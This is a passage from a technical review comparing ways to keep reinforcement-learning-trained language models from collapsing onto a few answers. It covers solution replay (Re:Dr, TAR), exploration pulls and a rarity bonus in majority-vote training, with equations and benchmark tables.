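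**L_replay = −(1/k) · Σ (log-probability of a stored response / its length in tokens)**

Every stored solution has the same weight, however often the model found it. The method is called Re:Dr when the loss is added to Dr. GRPO and Re:Max when it is added to MaxRL.

In the tabular model, replay with weight λ changes the logit of a stored answer by λ(1/k − p) per unit of training time, where k is the number of stored answers and p is the model's probability of giving that answer. As the answer becomes rare, this push approaches λ/k, while the push from a verifier reward approaches zero. With λ = 0.1, two stored answers and a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, a stored answer with probability 0.0001 gets a push of about 0.05 from replay and 0.00001 from the reward.

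Theorem P.3 in the same work turns this into a guarantee. It assumes exact expected gradients, very small steps and a buffer that no longer changes. Let M be the largest factor by which the method multiplies the gradient of P, and L_0 the tabular replay loss at the start, the average of −log p over the stored answers. Then every stored answer satisfies

**p ≥ exp(−k(L_0 + M/λ)) at all later times**

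In the proof, λ times the replay loss, minus a term that rewards correctness, always falls during training. The correctness term can rise by at most M, so the replay loss can rise by at most M/λ. A stored answer's probability therefore cannot go to zero, because that would make the loss infinite.

The guaranteed floor can be extremely low. For stored answers at 0.50 and 0.02, with M = 1 and λ = 0.1, it is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. But a stronger conclusion follows from the same equations. The falling quantity has a lower limit, so the updates must shrink towards zero, and that can happen only as every stored answer approaches 1/k and all other answers vanish. **Stored answers therefore become equally likely in the long run, and correct answers outside the buffer disappear.**

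The experiments with Qwen2.5-0.5B support replay but not all of this explanation. One version stored only the first correct solution to each question. Averaged over the five ModeBench tasks, the results were:

| Training | Diversity among correct responses | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 0.004 | 0.444 |
| Replay of the first solution only | 0.218 | 0.707 |
| Re:Dr | 0.372 | 0.796 |

The tabular model predicts that storing a single solution per question will lead to only that solution being given, so diversity will be zero. Instead, storing one solution produced 58 per cent of Re:Dr's gain in diversity. Much of the benefit must therefore come from something the tabular model leaves out. Dr. GRPO's repetitive samples may have left it with little to learn from. Replaying one success per question still trains the model on varied text, and shared parameters could spread that variety between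 questions.

Storing several solutions helps further, and so does weighting them equally. Equal weights gave 0.32 more distinct solutions per eight responses than weights based on how often the model found each solution, with no detectable change in pass@8.

The gains were smaller in a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, where Re:Dr raised diversity by 0.13 and pass@8 by 0.28. Replay also helped with ordinary mathematics, where the checker tests only the final answer and the buffer can hold just one solution per question. On AMC23, Dr. GRPO lowered pass@32 from 0.875 to 0.767, while it was 0.850 with Re:Dr. Re:Max barely improved on MaxRL in this setting because MaxRL had already kept most of the coverage.

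The method needs little extra memory or time. The buffers took less than half a megabyte on average, and training Qwen2.5-0.5B took 2.4 per cent longer. The method mainly requires a program that can check whether two correct responses give the same solution. A verifier's mistakes may also do more harm, because the method never removes a stored response, so a wrong solution stays in training once it is accepted.

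A KL penalty can do better than replay when the original model already gives varied answers. On snack planning, a strong penalty gave a diversity of 0.93, compared with 0.56 for Re:Dr, and a pass@8 of 0.83, compared with 0.80. On the equation task, the same penalty limited pass@8 to 0.21, while Re:Dr reached 0.82.

### Replay only when an answer is fading

Targeted Adaptive Replay (TAR), from Li and colleagues, fills its memory before reinforcement learning begins. The original model answers each training question 128 times, and the method keeps a few correct responses that differ in meaning according to an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors. It replays a stored response only if the response has become less likely than it was under the original model. The strength of replay is

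max(1 − e^(−b), 0)

where b is the average fall in log-probability per token. TAR therefore tries to restore what training has suppressed, without pushing all stored responses towards equal probability.

The switch appears to protect accuracy. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, TAR averaged 24.9 pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 24.8 for GRPO and 21.7 for training on the same stored responses all the time. The evidence for better coverage is weaker. Average pass@8 was 46.9 with TAR and 45.4 with GRPO, but most of the difference came from a 7.5-point gain on AMC23, which is equivalent to three of its 40 questions. Without AMC23, the average gain is about 0.3 points.

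Neither form of replay helps with an answer that the model never samples. TAR draws 128 responses per question, and the ModeBench runs also drew 128, in eight passes of 16. If an answer's probability stays at 0.001, the chance that it appears at least once in 128 samples is 12 per cent. At 0.0001, it is about 1 per cent. Easier questions, hints or much more sampling may bring such an answer into the buffer, where replay can use it.

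### Exploration in majority-vote training

TTRL has no verifier to say which answers are worth storing. The remaining option is exploration, in the sense of any added term that keeps probability spread over many answers. Hwang and Hwang work out how strong it must be. They start with the agreement reward and add a pull towards equal probabilities, with strength c:

**rate of change of z_i = p_i(p_i − S2) + c(1/n − p_i)**

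where n is the number of possible answers and S2 the collision probability. The outcome depends on two boundaries:

| Strength of the pull | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| c below 1/n | One answer dominates |
| c between 1/n and n/(4(n − 1)) | One answer dominates or all become equal, depending on the start |
| c above n/(4(n − 1)) | All answers become equally likely |

To see where the upper boundary comes from, suppose the leader has probability m and the other answers share the rest equally. The leader's logit and the others change at the same rate when

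c = (n/(n − 1)) · m(1 − m)

The right-hand side is largest at m = ½, where it equals n/(4(n − 1)). If the pull is stronger than this maximum, no state with a leader can last.

With ten answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. At c = 0.2, a leading answer that starts with a probability above 0.235 ends at 0.765, while one that starts lower loses its lead entirely. Collapse is therefore easiest to prevent early in training. TTRL's majority reward requires a stronger pull. For ten answers and groups of 16, without GRPO's division, the boundaries are 0.36 and 0.77, compared with 0.09 and 0.24 for an agreement reward computed from the same groups.

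Equal probabilities are hardly a useful result, and a question with free-form answers has no fixed n. Hwang and Hwang therefore also study a rarity bonus. A sample whose answer appears N_a times in a group of G gets an extra reward of

c_b · log(G / N_a)

Near collapse, a typical group that still has a learning signal contains G − 1 samples of the leading answer and one other. The leader earns 1 for winning the vote, and the other answer earns a larger bonus. The other answer comes out ahead when

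**c_b > 1 / log(G − 1)**

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the bonus needed depends on whether it is added before or after that division. If the bonus is already part of the reward, the division rescales both together and the threshold stays the same. If it is added afterwards, it must outweigh a majority reward that the division has already enlarged. In the group above, the majority reward has a standard deviation of √(G − 1)/G, so the division turns a gap of 1 into G/√(G − 1), which is about 3 for G = 8.

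A model that still gives varied answers needs somewhat less than one that has nearly collapsed:

| Threshold for c_b, free-form answers | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus before the division | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Bonus after it, varied model | 1.38 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Bonus after it, nearly collapsed model | 1.55 | 1.53 | 1.67 | 1.95 |

For a varied model, the threshold after the division is two to three times as high. These values assume that one answer leads and the others are equally likely.

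### The bonus on real mathematics problems

Hwang and Hwang tested the thresholds by adding the bonus to their TTRL runs on MATH-500, with groups of 8. The leading answer was wrong at the start for half the problems. They counted a problem as collapsed when at least 95 per cent of its samples agreed.

In all six runs, adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division left at most 2 per cent of the assessed problems collapsed after 200 steps. Adding the same bonus after the division left between 62 and 77 per cent collapsed, about as many as with no bonus. Tests of other strengths placed the threshold between 0.45 and 0.6 for a bonus added before the division, and between 1.2 and 1.8 for one added after it. The single-question model predicted these thresholds well, at 0.51 and 1.38, even though the problems shared parameters.

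The bonus kept more correct answers among the samples, with a pass@32 of 0.710 compared with 0.561 for ordinary TTRL. But it cancelled nearly all of TTRL's gain in single-sample accuracy. Pass@1 was 0.365 with the bonus, 0.481 with ordinary TTRL, and 0.354 before training.

Keeping rare correct answers helps only if something can later pick them out. When a separate reward model chose among 32 solutions, the untrained model was the most accurate at 0.603, followed by training with the bonus at 0.569 and ordinary TTRL at 0.526. The majority answer was wrong on unusually many of these problems, and ordinary TTRL would help more where the majority is usually right.

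A bonus for rarer answers, however large, cannot on average make a correct answer more likely than a wrong majority answer. The bonus depends only on how often each answer appears, so it applies the same rule to every answer and keeps their probabilities in the same order. If the wrong answer has probability 0.55 and the correct one 0.45, the bonus can bring them closer to 50–50 but cannot put the correct answer ahead. The order can change only through chance, the influence of other questions, or information about which answer is correct.

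### Requirements and costs

The last column compares single-sample accuracy with the same kind of training without the remedy, in percentage points.

| Remedy | Needs a verifier | Must identify matching answers | Change in single-sample accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-GRPO | Yes | No | 0 to +2.8 in its own tests, −2.7 to −0.7 in tests by Lochab and colleagues |
| Inverse-probability scaling | Needs a reward for each answer | Yes | Main tests measured valid answers found |
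| UCPO | Yes | No | −2.0 to +0.2 |
| Re:Dr | Yes | Yes | +0.4 to +7.8 on six mathematics tests |
| TAR | Yes | No, but compares meanings | +0.1 for Qwen2.5-0.5B |
| Rarity bonus in TTRL | No | Yes | −11.6 |

A KL penalty and a lower learning rate don't need their own verifier or a way to match answers, and they changed pass@1 by at most half a point in the Qwen2.5-7B comparison, so they are sensible first choices for mathematics with a final-answer checker. Replay is more useful when a program can tell different solutions apart. The rarity bonus makes sense mainly when a good selector will choose among many samples, because a user who takes only one sample gets most of the drawbacks without the benefit.
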